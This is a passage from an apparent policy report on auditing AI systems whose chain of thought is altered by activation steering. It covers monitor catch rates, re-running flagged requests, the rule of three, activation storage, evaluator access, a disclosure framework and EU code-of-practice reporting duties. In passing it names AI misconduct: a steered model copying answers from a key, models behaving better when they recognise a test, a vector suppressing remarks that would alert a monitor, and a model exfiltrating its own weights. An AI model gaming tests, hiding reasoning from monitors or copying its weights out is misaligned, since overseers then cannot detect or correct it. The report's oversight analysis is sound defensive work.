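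| Harmful cases among them | 200 | about 10 |
| Harmful cases caught | 160 | about 8 |
| Harmful cases missed | 40 | about 192 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The second column comes from 200 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 8. Chance alone would usually put the number anywhere between 3 and 13.

Even 8 is an optimistic estimate, because re-running the same prompt with steering off produces different activations, and the model may then do the task honestly. If it repeats the misconduct only half the time, the monitor catches 4 cases. The reasoning written in the re-run explains the new answer and may be unrelated to the original one. For an agent, the files and websites it used may also have changed since the steered run, and any harm has already happened.

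Comparing the steered and written answers can recover some of this evidence. Disagreements are worth investigating, but many will have innocent causes. Sampling can produce different answers even with identical settings, so the auditor should also repeat some steered runs. If two steered runs disagree 4% of the time and a steered and a written run disagree 10% of the time, steering and the missing text account for about 6 points. Answers can also differ because longer reasoning corrects mistakes. In one of Vitenko's tests, the model was 13.7 points less accurate when it had to answer as soon as four trial answers in a row agreed than when it could continue.

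Agreement between a steered run and a written run is even weaker evidence. In the problem about the pens, a steered model that copies 23 from the answer key will give the same answer as a written run that works it out.

The operator can do better by choosing which requests to re-run instead of drawing them at random. If a probe flags 5% of requests and those include half of the harmful ones, the monitor could catch up to 80 harmful requests (100 × 0.8). A smaller random sample would still help the operator find kinds of misconduct that the probe misses and estimate how common misconduct is.

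Clean results also need careful reading. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean as many as 1,000 failures in a million requests. The invented service has a rate of 0.02%, so a random test of 3,000 requests would have a 55% chance of containing no misconduct. The operator would need 15,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.02%.

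The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. With a monitor that catches 80% of failures, the limit for 3,000 trials rises to about 0.125%. The trials also have to resemble real use, which they don't if the model recognises the test and behaves better.

### Keeping activations for an investigation

Storing the activations from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for a million requests of 500 tokens each would take about 131 terabytes, or about 4 terabytes per layer. Most operators would do better to keep the weights, the exact tokens, the steering log and the software version, so that they can recompute the activations. They could then store activations only for flagged requests and a small random sample. Storing every layer for 1% of requests would take about 1.3 terabytes.

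The saved activations are useful because recomputing them can fail. An operator may retire a model or change its software, and small numerical differences between machines can add up. For requests in the saved sample, an investigator can check whether the recomputed activations match the originals. Activations contain information about what users wrote, so operators should protect them as they would the transcripts.

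### When to require written reasoning

A fixed rule for when the model must write out its reasoning is better than leaving that choice to the model or to whoever is paying for the tokens. An operator could require full written reasoning, with steering off, before any action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or a change to access rights. The operator could also require it when a probe raises an alarm or when the model is much more capable than its monitor. Software would have to enforce the rule by blocking the action until the monitor has read the reasoning.

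Such a rule is worthwhile where the money saved justifies the detections lost. Suppose that written reasoning adds 1,000 tokens to each of the million requests, at $10 per million tokens. Writing all of it costs $10,000, and re-running 5% costs $500. Steering then saves $9,500 but misses 152 cases that the monitor would have caught, a saving of $62.50 per missed case. This leaves out the cost of running the monitor and reviewing false alarms, as well as the value of faster answers.

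For a service that helps pupils with arithmetic, a bad answer probably does less than $62.50 of damage, and a teacher can check it without seeing the model's reasoning. Recording the settings, running the comparisons and re-running a small sample would be a reasonable audit. But if each harmful case is a fraudulent payment of $5,000, the 152 missed cases cost $760,000, so the $9,500 saving isn't worth it.

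Experts interviewed by UK AISI disagree about whether monitoring an agent's actions, with safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. Until there is better evidence, an operator who removes written reasoning from a high-stakes system and relies on monitoring its actions is assuming that it will be. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take the stricter view that gains in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

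### Who needs access to the internals

An ordinary user needs to know only that a steering vector was active and roughly what it was for, but an outside evaluator needs to be able to switch it off. The company could allow this without handing over the weights by offering an interface with three settings: steering off, steering on, and a random vector of the same size. That would be enough for most of the comparisons above, though the evaluator would have to trust that the settings did what the company described.

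Auditors need deeper access to a model to work with its activations. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to internals because a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. It also mentions evaluations that use steering. An evaluator running one needs to know about any vector the operator has already added, since the evaluator's vector and the operator's could reinforce or cancel each other.

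Evaluators often get much less than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. There are some precedents for greater access. METR has read raw chains of thought from participating companies under agreed terms, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside evaluation of monitorability by UK AISI.

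### Five conditions for disclosure

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) proposes what leading developers should report. It describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for each. The last column of the table below applies this framework to steering, which the paper does not discuss.

| Condition | What the developer discloses | How steering could break the condition |
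|---|---|---|
| The CoT exists, and complex reasoning needs it | Raw CoT and relevant architecture details, to qualified outsiders | The model answers directly |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | The text becomes compressed or changes language |
| It reflects the model's computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | The vector favours an answer and the text justifies it |
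| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes | The vector suppresses remarks that would raise an alarm |
| The CoT adds something to the record of actions | Catch rates with and without the CoT | Too little text remains to help |

Davies and Bearman would limit access to raw reasoning to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. They accept that competitors could train their own models on the text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. Anthropic has likewise warned that sharing details of a model's architecture carries a high risk of leaks.

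They also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish. All three fully disclosed how much the chain of thought helps a monitor, but only partly disclosed the other four indicators. The companies' methods differ too much to compare their results directly, and outsiders can't easily repeat tests that use private data.

Developers can choose their own tests under this framework, which makes it harder to train a model for one particular benchmark. But it also lets a company measure an unsteered model and release a steered one. Davies and Bearman partly address this problem by asking developers to report important differences between the monitoring setup they tested and the one they use. Developers could also state next to every score whether steering was on and at what strength.

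Publishing bad results may not change much by itself. Davies and Bearman conclude from OpenAI's decision to release Astra that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Union has gone further by giving companies a regulator to report to. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Constantin points out that the 2025 position paper requested reports on monitorability, and the code has signatories file them with the Commission's AI Office.

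None of the provisions most relevant to steering mentions it by name, but several would probably apply:

- Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a report that describes its architecture and versions. The report should include information needed to judge safeguards, and the code's own example is a chain of thought that has become less legible to people.
- If they deliberately change a model on the market in a way that undermines their case for its safety, they must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Adding a vector that greatly improves direct answers could count as such a change.
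- They give independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chains of thought of both "if available".
- After a serious incident, they report its root cause, including the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. A steering vector would be one such factor.

The words "if available" leave a gap. When steering has removed the written reasoning, evaluators have no chains of thought to read, even if the company withholds nothing.

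Signatories need good records to meet the reporting deadlines. They have two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that had not logged its steering settings would have little chance of reconstructing them in that time. Signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years and, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, records of their safety and risk management for at least ten.

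Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). But companies still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena notes that no one requires them to disclose that they made these decisions. Operators of steered systems make the same kind of choice when they set the strength of a vector and the share of requests to re-run. An operator who re-runs 5% of requests should have to explain why 5% is enough.

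Many steered systems will fall outside these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Most published steering experiments used small open models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and steer. A bank that steers one of these models to approve payments might have no duty under the code to report the vector, so its own auditors would have to ask for the log.
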